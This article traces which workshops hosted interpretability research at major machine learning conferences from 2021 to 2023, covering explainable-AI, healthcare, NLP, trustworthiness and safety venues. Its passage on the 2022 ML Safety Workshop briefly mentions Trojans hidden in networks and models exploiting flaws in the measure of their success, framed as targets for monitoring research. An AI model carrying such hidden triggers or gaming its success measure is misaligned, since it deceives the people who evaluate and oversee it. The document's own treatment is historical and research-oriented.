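# Where interpretability research was shown at machine learning conferences, 2021–2023

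## What were the venues for interpretability research before 2021?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine learning model produces its outputs. Such explanations are needed because a neural network acquires its behaviour as training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals, and the three most influential general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

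From 2016 to 2020, ICML hosted a general workshop on interpretability every year. From 2021 to 2023, none of the three conferences had a series like this, and researchers presented their papers at workshops on narrower or related topics, or posted them on blogs and forums.

### How a machine learning conference works

Authors submit finished papers to the main track, where reviewers from across the field reject most of them, and the conference publishes the rest in its proceedings. Workshops run alongside the main track and are meetings on one theme, usually a day long, that volunteers propose and organise. In its call for workshop proposals, ICML (2021) described workshops as an informal forum for emerging questions, and wanted their topics to focus more on open problems and new ideas than the main conference does. Workshop papers are short, often four pages, and authors can usually submit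 unfinished work.

Most workshop papers are also non-archival, meaning that the workshop does not formally publish them and authors can submit the same work elsewhere. In July 2018, for example, Sara Hooker and three co-authors gave a ten-minute talk called "Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates" at ICML's interpretability workshop. The work later appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2019 as "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks". Authors can also show one paper at two workshops. "Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders", by Umang Bhatt and colleagues, was a poster at an ICML workshop on explainable AI in July 2020 (*Poster Session 2*), and was on the programme of the explainable AI workshop at IJCAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, the following January.

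Workshop organisers must apply afresh each year, and the conference's workshop chairs choose among the proposals. Under the NeurIPS (2022) rules, a proposal could have at most three pages on the programme and two on the organisers. Reviewers assessed it, and the chairs then decided by consensus instead of adding up scores. Belonging to an established series counted neither for nor against a proposal, and the chairs complained that some returning workshops had relied too heavily on their past popularity. If several strong proposals covered similar topics, the chairs accepted only one. ICML's 2021 criteria included novelty, which may have put returning workshops at a disadvantage, and applicants had to list similar events at ICML and NeurIPS from the previous year or two.

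A young field has good reasons to want a recurring workshop. Authors can get feedback quickly. In 2020 the organisers of ICML's interpretability workshop took submissions until 22 June, sent out decisions by 8 July and met on 17 July, so an author could get reactions to a half-finished idea in under four weeks. Workshop organisers also recruit their own reviewers, which gives a paper with an unfamiliar method a better chance of reaching someone who knows the method. NeurIPS asked organisers to find enough reviewers for three reviews per paper, with nobody reviewing more than three papers. Workshops also let people meet, and the NeurIPS chairs named forming communities as one of a workshop's two goals.

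In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field they work in, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount that many people analysing language models had struggled to find an audience. BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on the subject, began in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. The dates alone don't show whether the workshop helped bring about the track or both resulted from the same rise in interest.

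### Three lines of work

People who called their work interpretability in those years were often doing quite different things.

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph $x$ "dog" with score $S(x)$, one of the simplest methods computes the size of the derivative $|\partial S / \partial x_i|$ for each pixel $i$, which measures how strongly the score would respond to a slight change in that pixel. Plotted as an image, these values form a saliency map, ideally with the highest values on the dog and not on the lawn behind it. Saliency was the dominant interpretability method in computer vision at the time, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. It also made up much of explainable AI (XAI), the research that produces explanations of model decisions for users, developers or regulators. XAI also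 includes other kinds of explanation, such as a bank's software telling a rejected applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan.

Researchers who analysed language models and published at natural language processing (NLP) conferences mostly asked what a model represents internally. One of their standard techniques is the probe, a small classifier trained to identify a grammatical property of a word, such as whether it is a noun, using only the list of numbers that represents the word at some layer of the model. Success on new sentences is evidence that the representation contains this information. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe note that without careful controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information.

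A circuit is a small set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe's example is a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, traced this ability to pairs of attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. One head copies onto each token (a word or a piece of one) a record of the token before it. At the final "A", a later head attends to earlier tokens whose record is also "A". Those tokens are "B", so the head raises the probability of "B" as the next output. Experimenters can test this causal claim by disabling the heads and checking whether the prediction fails. The account is still partial. A stricter definition of a circuit requires a complete causal path from input to output, which would also mean explaining how the model recognises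 the repeating pattern and how attention to earlier tokens turns into a prediction.

### Where the term "mechanistic interpretability" came from

Researchers found the earliest circuits in image models. Chris Olah, who had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" for this work. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term's first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. A slide timeline in Wiegreffe (2024) dates it to March 2020. The passage that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote from the first article has only the adjective, where Olah and his co-authors set out to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

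Olah explained the choice in two social media posts in 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce. He wanted to distinguish his work on circuits from much of what was called interpretability around 2018, notably saliency maps, which many of his colleagues at Google Brain deeply distrusted. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted people who reacted that way to see that he meant something different and give it a second look. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, he said he is interested in how neural networks accomplish tasks that no programmer knows how to program directly.

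These recollections were posted about four years after the term appeared, but the published record fits them. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven papers from 2016 to 2020 as evidence of growing doubt about saliency methods. Hooker's 2018 talk was part of the same trend. She and her co-authors deleted the pixels that an attribution method ranked as most important, retrained the model on what remained, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

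The contrast Olah drew made most sense in computer vision, which had most of the prestige. Saphra counted more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers citing the main computer vision conference as citing any ACL conference. The contrast applied less to NLP, where researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency methods and were already studying attention, individual neurons and internal representations, sometimes with causal interventions. A few had written of "mechanisms" inside models before 2020. So when circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field that already had its own methods, results and workshop.

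### The Workshop on Human Interpretability and its neighbours

At the general conferences, the main series was ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, which began in 2016. Its organisers wanted to bring together researchers who study the interpretability of predictive models, build interpretable models, or develop ways to interpret black boxes after training. The 2018 edition in Stockholm is a fair example, with seventeen contributed talks, three invited talks and a panel. Several of the talks extended or tested feature attribution, and others dealt with counterfactual explanations, fraud detection, or whether a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it. Judging by the titles, nobody presented an attempt to reverse engineer a trained network. In 2019 WHI combined with a workshop on interactive data analysis to form ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning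 (HILL)* (2019), which included an hour of contributed talks on interpretability and a discussion of a Californian law on pretrial detention. WHI returned under its own name in 2020 and was held online. The call for papers from ICML (2020) announced a special focus on interpretability in practice, and the invited speakers included legal scholars and an official of the Monetary Authority of Singapore. The topics were still broad enough to admit work on circuits, since they included the interpretation of deep neural networks and "visual analytics of model innards".

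Other, shorter-lived workshops ran during WHI's years. NeurIPS had one on interpretable machine learning in complex systems in 2016. The busiest point was ICML 2020, which had two besides WHI. *ML Interpretability for Scientific Discovery* met on the same Friday as WHI, and *XXAI* met the next day. XXAI's organisers counted heatmap explanations of classifiers among the field's important successes and asked for methods that went beyond them. Olah and his colleagues had begun publishing the Circuits thread four months earlier, so views on saliency clearly differed. XXAI also departed from the usual non-archival practice when Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues (2022) published revised and extended versions of its papers as a book, *xxAI*. Explanation papers also appeared at workshops on other themes. HAMLETS, a NeurIPS workshop on human-in-the-loop machine learning in December 2020, included one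 that explained recurrent networks by perturbing parts of a sequence.

### When the series last ran

The fifth WHI took place on 17 July 2020, according to ICML's page, and seems to have been the last. It is not among the thirty workshops ICML listed for 2021, and none of its seven 2020 organisers is listed as an organiser of any of them.

It is unclear why the series stopped. Nothing in the 2020 call suggests that the organisers meant it to be the final edition, and they do not appear to have published a reason afterwards. They may not have applied again, or they may have applied and been rejected, since the public list shows only accepted workshops. A general bias against old series probably wasn't the reason, because the same 2021 list includes the eighth edition of a workshop on automated machine learning and a computational biology workshop that had run for five years. Competition from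 similar proposals is more plausible, though there is no direct evidence for it. The chairs accepted a workshop on explainable AI from a different team, along with more specialised ones on healthcare and on recourse for people whom an algorithm has turned down.

By the start of 2021, WHI had met for the last time, though its organisers had not announced an end. XXAI and the workshop on scientific discovery would not return to ICML that summer. HILL did return, and its organisers had listed learning algorithms with strong explainability among their main concerns in 2020, but interpretability was only one of its topics and the workshop was mostly about interactive learning. BlackboxNLP continued every year at the NLP conferences. The organisers of *AIMLAI'20* (2020) had just held their third workshop on interpretable machine learning, and VISxAI (2020) had brought interactive visual explanations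 of AI methods to a visualisation conference in October. In earlier years, the VISxAI organisers had invited the best entries to submit extended versions to Distill, the journal where the circuits researchers, who had no workshop of their own, were publishing.

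## Was there really no interpretability workshop from 2021 to 2023?

At least seven workshops on interpretability or explanation met at ICML and NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. Only one of them, on healthcare, met more than once. Most of the others dealt with a particular application or group of users, and none of the workshops was about circuits.

The count depends on what qualifies as an interpretability workshop. The table below includes workshops whose title or official abstract makes interpreting models, or explaining their decisions, the main subject. It excludes workshops on wider themes, such as ICML's 2021 HILL workshop, even if their organisers welcomed papers on explanation. The algorithmic recourse workshop is a closer call, but the table includes it because ICML described it as being about giving explanations and recommendations to people whom an automated decision has treated unfavourably.

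| Year | Conference | Workshop | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ICML | Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI | Foundations and limits of XAI in general |
| 2021 | ICML | Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare | Medical models that clinicians can check |
| 2021 | ICML | Algorithmic Recourse | Explanations for people affected by decisions |
| 2021 | NeurIPS | eXplainable AI approaches for debugging and diagnosis | Explanations for developers |
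| 2022 | ICML | Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare, 2nd edition | As in 2021 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS | None on the published preliminary list | |
| 2023 | ICML | Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare, 3rd edition | As in 2021 |
| 2023 | NeurIPS | XAI in Action | Uses of XAI in different fields |

The NeurIPS rows are close to complete, because the workshop chairs announced their selections every year. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops* (Goldenberg, Nakashole and colleagues, 2021) lists all 60 accepted workshops, and *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023) lists 58. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports 63 acceptances but names only the 59 workshops that were still going ahead. One of the missing four was on efficient language processing, according to NeurIPS's *Workshops* page. NeurIPS accepted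 181 workshops over the three years, and the published lists include two dedicated to explanation.

ICML's 2021 list is also complete, and three of its thirty workshops were dedicated to interpretability. For ICML in 2022 and 2023, and for ICLR in all three years, the table may be missing workshops that qualified. ICLR has no row in the table. Its 2023 workshop on trustworthy machine learning for healthcare gave its best paper award to interpretability research, according to HKUST SMART Lab's *1st TML4H Workshop Successfully Concluded* (2023), but the workshop's theme was trustworthiness in general.

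The Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB) workshop at NeurIPS 2023 is a borderline case, because tracing a model's behaviour to its causes overlaps with interpretability. Counting it would add one row for 2023 but would not change the answer much, since it was a new workshop on a specific problem.

### The general workshop of 2021

The closest thing to a successor to WHI was the ICML workshop *Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI*, which met online on 23 July 2021. The organisers thought that XAI lacked foundations, and they listed six bottlenecks in their abstract, published by ICML. For example, XAI had no theoretical definition, no explanation task had a widely used formulation, and how to evaluate whether an explanation is correct remained an open problem. They also wanted to know how an intuitive explanation, such as a score for each input feature,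 relates to a network's ability to generalise, and whether explanations could guide the design of better architectures.

This remit was broad. The organisers called the interpretation of networks' internal mechanisms "a compelling yet controversial topic" on their website, so a paper on circuits would have been within scope. The format also suited early work, because authors could send an extended abstract of two to four pages, did not have to make it anonymous, and could resubmit it to a conference or journal afterwards.

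ICML lists 39 accepted papers for the workshop. Judging by the titles, around a third tested or criticised explanation methods. Michael Neely and three co-authors argued that XAI methods tend to disagree with each other. Dylan Slack and colleagues argued that people can manipulate feature attributions and counterfactual explanations (descriptions of a change to the input that would have altered the decision). Five papers were about explaining graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules or social networks. Around a quarter had no obvious connection to explanation and dealt with topics such as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

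"How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?", by Roland Zimmermann, Judith Borowski and colleagues, came closest of the papers to circuits research. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to strongly activate one unit of a network, and the articles in the Circuits thread used such images to label what units detect. Zimmermann and his colleagues showed people visualisations of a unit and asked which of two patches, when covered up, would change the unit's response more. The visualisations helped, but about as much as ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit. So a paper at an ICML workshop in 2021 did test a central tool of circuits research, though the people testing it were outside that research.

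This workshop appears to have run only once. ICML gave a lot of time to explanation that year, but workshop organisers had split the topic between them, and some sessions clashed. The healthcare workshop, for example, met on the same Friday as this one.

### Healthcare, the series that did recur

The ICML workshop *Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare* began in 2021. Its organisers argued that clinicians cannot easily verify a black-box model's predictions, and that better explanations would make medical systems more trustworthy and therefore easier to deploy. They invited work on explaining existing models and on building models that are interpretable from the start, for instance by using clinical knowledge.

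Some of the posters show what this meant in practice. Song Wei, Yao Xie and Rishikesan Kamaleswaran worked on early warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Widely used systems give an alarm without a reason that a doctor can check. Their alternative was a simpler statistical model that learns a graph of which bodily disturbances tend to precede which others, and they reported accuracy comparable to that of a strong black-box method. Mitchell Naylor and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from clinical notes and compared the quality of explanations across models, from logistic regression to the language model BERT. One of their measures was stability. If $\Phi(x)$ is the explanation for an input $x$, the local Lipschitz estimate is the largest value of

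$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

over inputs $x'$ close to $x$. A high value means that a tiny change in a patient's record can produce a very different explanation, which would make the explanation hard to rely on.

Another poster dealt with a problem that rarely arises outside medicine. Explaining a diagnosis by showing the doctor a similar earlier case compromises the earlier patient's privacy, so Helena Montenegro, Wilson Silva and Jaime Cardoso compared ways of anonymising the images while keeping the signs of disease visible, and found drawbacks in every existing method. As at the XAI workshop, some posters had little to do with interpretability. One introduced an architecture for outlining organs in medical scans, and its abstract reports only better performance.

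The workshop came back as ICML's *2nd Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare (IMLH)* in 2022, when the organisers extended the invitation to researchers in public health, computational biology and biomedical informatics. The *Call for Papers* (2022) welcomed preliminary work and position papers, and listed the difference between personalised and population-level interpretation methods among its topics. ICML's *3rd Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare (IMLH)* (2023) met on 28 July 2023. Its programme contains 44 distinct author lists, and three of the ten organisers (Yuyin Zhou, Xiaoxiao Li and Yifan Peng) had also organised the first edition.

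So ICML did have a recurring interpretability workshop throughout the period, run each time by some of the same people. But it was of limited use to researchers whose work had no medical application. Someone with a result about how a language model completes a sentence, for example, could hardly have submitted it.

The Algorithmic Recourse workshop of 2021 was narrower still. Its organisers asked which practical, legal and ethical considerations bear on a decision-maker who offers recourse, how people understand and act on explanations, and which advances in explainability and causal inference would be needed for recourse. Lawyers and psychologists were as relevant to these questions as machine learning researchers.

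### Explanations for developers at NeurIPS 2021

The one dedicated workshop at NeurIPS 2021, *eXplainable AI approaches for debugging and diagnosis*, was for a different audience. In the official abstract, the organisers restricted XAI to helping developers or researchers find out what is wrong with their own models. These users already know a lot about the models and don't need a simplified explanation. The organisers complained that deep learning models were developed mostly by trial and error, guided mainly by aggregate scores on old benchmarks. They hoped to bring XAI researchers together with people in visual analytics, who build interactive tools for inspecting models.

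Its aim was therefore fairly close to that of circuits research, which also seeks explanations for people who understand neural networks. The workshop's site, XAI4Debugging (2021), also listed a broad range of topics. These included new XAI methods for deep learning models, even if they had no application to debugging.

The organisers accepted regular papers of up to nine pages and published no official proceedings. Authors could send a paper they had also submitted to the NeurIPS main track, but they had to attach the conference reviews and a letter on what they had improved since, and withdraw the paper from the workshop if the main track accepted it. The workshop also offered newcomers more help than most of the other workshops did. A mentorship track paired young researchers with experienced ones to polish a draft, and another track let first-year doctoral students and master's students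 present a research plan.

The meeting on 14 December 2021 had twenty accepted papers, six presented as talks and fourteen as shorter spotlights. Feature attribution was again the most common subject. One paper presented a faster version of a popular attribution method for decision trees, another examined whether attribution methods attribute features correctly, and Gal Yona revisited the "sanity checks" for saliency maps. These checks scramble a network's learned weights to see whether the saliency map changes. If the map looks much the same, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. Julius Adebayo, who had led the 2018 paper that introduced the checks, was one of the five invited speakers.

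A few contributions studied the internals of models. Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov gave a talk on interpreting and controlling BERT through individual neurons, a team led by Bilal Alsallakh presented "Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks", and Jacob Andreas spoke about describing the features of deep networks in natural language. Antverg and Belinkov's talk is the most relevant here because it came from NLP researchers and dealt with changing a model's behaviour by intervening on its internal components. Work like this could be presented at a NeurIPS workshop on XAI, at least in 2021.

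### The gap in 2022

Outside medicine, 2022 had the fewest workshops dedicated to interpretability. The healthcare workshop met at ICML, but no workshop title on the NeurIPS preliminary list mentions interpretability or explanation. Researchers who wanted to present such work at a NeurIPS workshop had to find one on a broader theme, such as safety or trustworthy machine learning.

Competition for workshop slots does not obviously explain the gap. The NeurIPS chairs accepted 60 of 131 proposals in 2021 (46%), 63 of 106 in 2022 (59%) and 58 of 167 in 2023 (35%), so getting a workshop accepted was easiest in 2022. That year, Sedghi and colleagues also named subjects on which they had received many proposals, including reinforcement learning, federated learning, privacy, fairness and causality. Interpretability was not among them, and it was also missing from the equivalent passages by Goldenberg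 and colleagues in 2021 and Lin and colleagues in 2023. This is weak evidence that few people proposed an interpretability workshop, because the chairs gave only examples and did not publish the proposals they rejected.

The selection rules may also have influenced which workshops people proposed. In all three years the chairs criticised proposals for being too broad. A workshop on explanations for developers, or on the uses of XAI, is less open to that criticism than one on interpretability in general. This explanation is tentative, though, because workshops as broad as "Deep Reinforcement Learning" and "Bayesian Deep Learning" were accepted in 2021.

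### XAI in Action

NeurIPS next held a workshop dedicated to explanation, XAI in Action, on 16 December 2023, two years after the debugging workshop. Its organisers observed that researchers had produced so many explanation methods that it had become unclear what the methods were for. They wanted to examine actual and potential uses in healthcare, the natural sciences, auditing, fairness, law and language processing, and to find out whether lessons from one use carry over to another.

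XAI in Action's *Call for Papers* had one track for papers of up to six pages and another for software demonstrations, which authors would run live during the poster session. Submissions could be preliminary, and the workshop was non-archival. Authors also had to complete a short survey in which they explained their work to a non-expert, said what would have been lost without explainability, and named their method.

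The organisers suggested four methods as examples, which gives an idea of what they expected to receive:

- LIME approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple model that a person can read.
- SHAP divides a prediction among the input features, crediting each one with its average contribution across different combinations of the others.
- GradCAM marks the regions of an image that most affected a classifier's output.
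- Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a given training example had counted for more or less.

The first three are feature attribution, and influence functions are training-data attribution. All four relate an output to the inputs or training data without explaining the computation in between. The survey also allowed "others", so it was not limited to these four.

The programme of NeurIPS's *XAI in Action* lists at least 47 papers but gives only their authors, so the papers can't be reliably counted by method or field. Their topics did vary widely. IIL (2023), a music technology lab, announced a paper on explainable AI in live coding and in moving sounds around a space during a performance. Invited speakers included Su-In Lee on health and Leilani Gilpin on self-driving cars. Ulrike von Luxburg asked whether explainable AI can have theoretical guarantees, and Julius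 Adebayo discussed whether explanations produced after training are faithful to the model.

One of the four contributed talks, by Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel, was probably mechanistic. The programme gives no title for it, but judging by the names and the date, it was probably about their paper in the NeurIPS main track that year, "Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models". The paper measured how well people could understand individual units in a range of image models, and found that larger and newer models were no easier to understand. It did not reverse engineer a computation. If the talk was about this paper, it belonged to the same line of work as the feature visualisation paper at ICML in 2021, which Zimmermann and Brendel also co-wrote.

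The workshops rarely returned, but the same people kept meeting at them. Himabindu Lakkaraju, a Harvard researcher, co-organised the recourse workshop in 2021, gave the keynote at the healthcare workshop, was an invited speaker at the debugging workshop and co-wrote five of the 39 papers at ICML's XAI workshop. Two years later she co-organised XAI in Action. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and Mateja Jamnik presented a method for extracting readable rules from neural networks at the debugging workshop, and both had papers at the healthcare workshop and XAI in Action in 2023. In most years, XAI researchers could find a workshop if they were willing to adapt their topic to it. People who worked on circuits had fewer such connections and would have had to present their work as a contribution to healthcare, debugging or applied XAI.

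### BlackboxNLP and the venues outside

Researchers who studied language models could present at BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop that did not depend on NeurIPS or ICML. Its sixth edition took place in Singapore on 7 December 2023 at EMNLP, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, nine days before XAI in Action met in New Orleans.

The organisers of BlackboxNLP accepted 29 full papers and 17 extended abstracts from 66 submissions, or about 70%, according to the proceedings, *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2023). The extended abstracts were non-archival, but the full papers appeared in the proceedings, so researchers could get a citable, peer-reviewed publication from the workshop, which ICML's XAI workshop and XAI in Action did not offer. The organisers also gave poster space to at least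 19 interpretability papers from Findings, the series for papers that EMNLP accepts but does not include in its main programme.

The 2023 topics covered most of what people called interpretability, including probing, feature attribution, explanations in ordinary language, interpretable architectures and opinions on the state of the field. They also included "mechanistic interpretability and reverse engineering of neural computations". None of the dedicated workshops at ICML and NeurIPS is known to have invited mechanistic interpretability work by name.

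Judging by the titles, at least five of the 46 accepted contributions fit that description. The most prominent was a full paper by Andrew Lee, Martin Wattenberg and Neel Nanda, one of the best-known members of the mechanistic interpretability community. It was about the internal representations of a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, and the organisers put it in the opening session of talks. Abhijith Chintam and colleagues identified the components of a language model responsible for gender bias, and then adapted them. The extended abstracts included a tool for interpreting attention heads and evidence for "backtracking circuits" in a model that had learned to search through trees. Antoine Bosselut gave one of the two invited talks, "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning". Most of the programme was still more traditional NLP analysis, for example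 of how models handle negation, quantifiers or scalar adverbs such as "very".

By late 2023, then, BlackboxNLP was an obvious place to submit a mechanistic paper on a language model. This may have been less true in 2021, when the term "mechanistic interpretability" was newer and fewer people worked on language model circuits. BlackboxNLP was also a workshop on language. Its organisers welcomed methods from computer vision and neuroscience, but a paper on a circuit in an image classifier would have been hard to justify at EMNLP.

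Another advantage of the NLP conferences was the interpretability track that ACL had added in 2020. An interpretability researcher in NLP could show an early result at BlackboxNLP, then submit the finished paper to the main conference, where reviewers knew the area. Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose history is the main source for the ACL track, both reviewed for BlackboxNLP in 2023. As insiders, they are probably reliable on the institutions of the NLP interpretability community, but perhaps less neutral about the newer mechanistic community.

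Medical imaging also had its own workshop, on explaining model predictions to physicians. iMIMIC (2021) met in September 2021 at MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing, and iMIMIC (2022) and iMIMIC (2023) followed there. With annual workshops at both ICML and MICCAI, explanation in medicine was better covered than explanation in any other application.

### The claim that survives

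From 2021 to 2023, no interpretability workshop at NeurIPS returned the following year, and the preliminary list for 2022 has no workshop dedicated to the subject. ICML hosted a general workshop on explainable AI in 2021, but the healthcare series is the only dedicated workshop confirmed there after that. None of the workshops listed for NeurIPS in these years, or for ICML in 2021, was explicitly about circuits or mechanistic interpretability. The same is probably true of ICML in 2022 and 2023 and of ICLR in all three years, but the evidence is less complete.

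## Which workshops on other subjects took interpretability papers?

Workshops on trustworthy machine learning, safety, the science of deep learning and attribution accepted interpretability papers, though some of these workshops did not mention the subject in their calls for papers. The papers were usually a small part of the programme. The main exception was the Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB) workshop at NeurIPS 2023, where papers on circuits and other model internals were probably the largest group.

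### Trustworthy machine learning

Trustworthy machine learning covers properties people want from a model besides accuracy, such as fairness, privacy and robustness to altered or unfamiliar inputs. Workshop organisers in this area usually counted interpretability among these properties. For instance, ICML's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* workshop (2021) accepted a paper by Ana Lucic and three co-authors on counterfactual explanations for models that combine many decision trees.

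A workshop of the same name, SRML for short, met online alongside ICLR on 29 April 2022. Its organisers wanted to connect theoretical and applied researchers in fields such as fairness, security and privacy. Their call for papers complained that most work studied fairness, privacy, transparency and interpretability separately, and it listed the intersection of these subjects as its first topic. They also invited work on any aspect of trustworthiness, so a paper purely about interpretability was eligible. Papers were limited to four pages, and the organisers published no proceedings.

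The ICLR list of accepted papers has 28 titles, five of which concern explanation. Two are about algorithmic recourse, which means advising people on how to get a different decision from a model, and one of these covers what happens when people follow the advice imperfectly. Another two are about justifying a language model's decisions, either by picking out the input words that support them or by writing an explanation in ordinary language. The fifth is about concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that a person can name, such as "has wings", and then base the decision on those concepts alone. The concept scores can carry extra information, and the paper is about ways to reduce this leakage. A sixth paper, on estimating how much individual training examples are worth, would count if the definition included training-data attribution. Judging by the titles, no paper was about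 reverse-engineering a network.

Acceptance did not guarantee these five papers much of an audience. The two best paper awards went to a robustness benchmark for 3D shapes and a paper on fairness. None of the six contributed talks was about explanation, so the five papers were shown only in the poster session. The organisers held it in an online meeting space from 7 to 8 p.m. US Eastern time, after a programme that had begun at 9:20 a.m. Martin Pawelczyk, the first author of both recourse papers, was at the University of Tübingen in Germany, where it was past midnight.

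Five of the SRML organisers, joined by Linyi Li, ran a similar workshop at NeurIPS that December. In NeurIPS's official abstract, *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* (TSRML), they called it the first attempt to bridge the gap between the security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning communities, although SRML had brought together most of the same communities about seven months earlier. On the workshop's website, TSRML (2022), they referred to a "workshop series". They gave interpretability as an example of the topics covered, again next to fairness, transparency, privacy and robustness.

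The TSRML organisers recommended at most six pages, though this was not a strict limit, and they let authors submit the same paper to other workshops or conferences. According to the TSRML call for papers, they excluded work already presented at NeurIPS or another machine learning conference.

Explanation had about the same share of the talks as it had of the papers at SRML. TSRML's *Schedule* (2022) lists six contributed talks, including one on TalkToModel, a system that lets people ask about a model's predictions in ordinary conversation. Been Kim, a Google researcher known for her work on interpretability, was one of eight invited speakers and a member of the closing panel. Everyone took part online, because TSRML was among the 15 workshops that NeurIPS held virtually on 9 December. The other 48 workshops that Sedghi and colleagues accepted were planned as in-person meetings in New Orleans.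 The TSRML organisers advertised an unofficial evening meet-up in New York, but authors elsewhere missed the informal conversations that make workshops useful to a young field.

### Safety

The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 included interpretability as part of monitoring, which covered the detection of undesirable behaviour and unexpected abilities. Monitoring was one of four areas into which the organisers divided safety research. The others were robustness (withstanding adversaries), alignment (building models that pursue human values, even though these are hard to specify) and systemic safety (using machine learning to reduce wider risks in how people handle AI, for example by improving cyberdefence). As far as the organisers knew, this was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to emphasise and openly discuss existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival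 or long-term future.

The organisers thought that interpretability could help people understand the goals or thought processes of advanced AI systems. Their other examples of monitoring included research on Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a network displays only under certain conditions, such as when a particular symbol appears in an image. They also included anomaly detection, which researchers had used to catch models exploiting flaws in the measure of their success.

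This aim suited circuits research better than the aims of the trustworthiness workshops did. Feature attribution is designed to explain a known decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. But if a model misbehaves only under an unknown condition, there may be no example of the misbehaviour to explain, and a saliency map is of little use until somebody finds one. In principle, a researcher who understands the network's internal computations could find the problem without an example. Nobody had shown in 2022 that circuits research could do this reliably for a large model, so the organisers were inviting the work for its potential.

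They also offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for good explanations of how the research related to existential risk. To win the second kind, authors had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies for reducing them. The prizes gave interpretability researchers an incentive to describe their work as safety research, including some who would have done the same work anyway. A large number of submissions would therefore be weak evidence of how many interpretability researchers were motivated by safety.

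### Explanation papers at NeurIPS 2022

No workshop on the preliminary list for NeurIPS 2022 was dedicated to interpretability. A page compiled by volunteers, Trustworthy ML Resources' *NeurIPS 2022* (2022), shows where some of the interpretability papers went. Authors added their own contributions, and the explainability category has seven entries.

| Where it appeared | Contribution | Subject |
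|---|---|---|
| Workshop on trustworthy embodied AI | "Does the explanation satisfy your needs?" | The properties that explanations can have |
| Workshop on attention | "Bounded logit attention" | A method for explaining image classifiers |
| Women in ML workshop | "A Brief History of Explainable AI" | An invited talk by Himabindu Lakkaraju |
| Main track | "What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand" | An evaluation of explanation methods with human participants |
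| Main track | "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" | Where a language model stores facts, and how to change them |
| Main track | "Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation" | Testing explanations by simulation before involving people |
| Main track | "Washing The Unwashable" | Whether anyone can detect explanations that make an unfair model look fair |

One of the two workshop papers was a general discussion of what makes an explanation suitable for its purpose. It went to a workshop on embodied AI, which is AI that acts in the physical world, for example by controlling a robot. The other went to a workshop on attention, which suited it because its method has the classifier attend to selected parts of an image. A reader looking for new work on explanation would have had to search both programmes and, if the volunteers' list is a good guide, would have found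 only one or two papers in each.

The list is incomplete. It omits the TalkToModel presentation at TSRML and everything from the ML Safety Workshop, so it can't show what proportion of interpretability papers went to workshops. It does show that the main track included several kinds of interpretability research in a year without a dedicated workshop. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, was the entry closest to circuits research and had a poster in the main conference hall.

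### The science of deep learning

A workshop on the science of deep learning could be a natural venue for interpretability research, depending on what its organisers meant by "science".

The *Science and Engineering of Deep Learning* (SEDL) workshop at ICLR 2021 was about how researchers ought to work. It followed a 2019 NeurIPS workshop on the boundary between science and engineering. In their abstract, the organisers wrote that this boundary had become harder to draw and that the community needed to agree on its values. They asked which scientific and engineering practices researchers should promote, and what broader impact those practices have. The call on the SEDL website lists topics such as peer review, ethical standards and the use of deep learning in scientific discovery, but not interpretability. The nearest topic is the trade-off between privacy and transparency.

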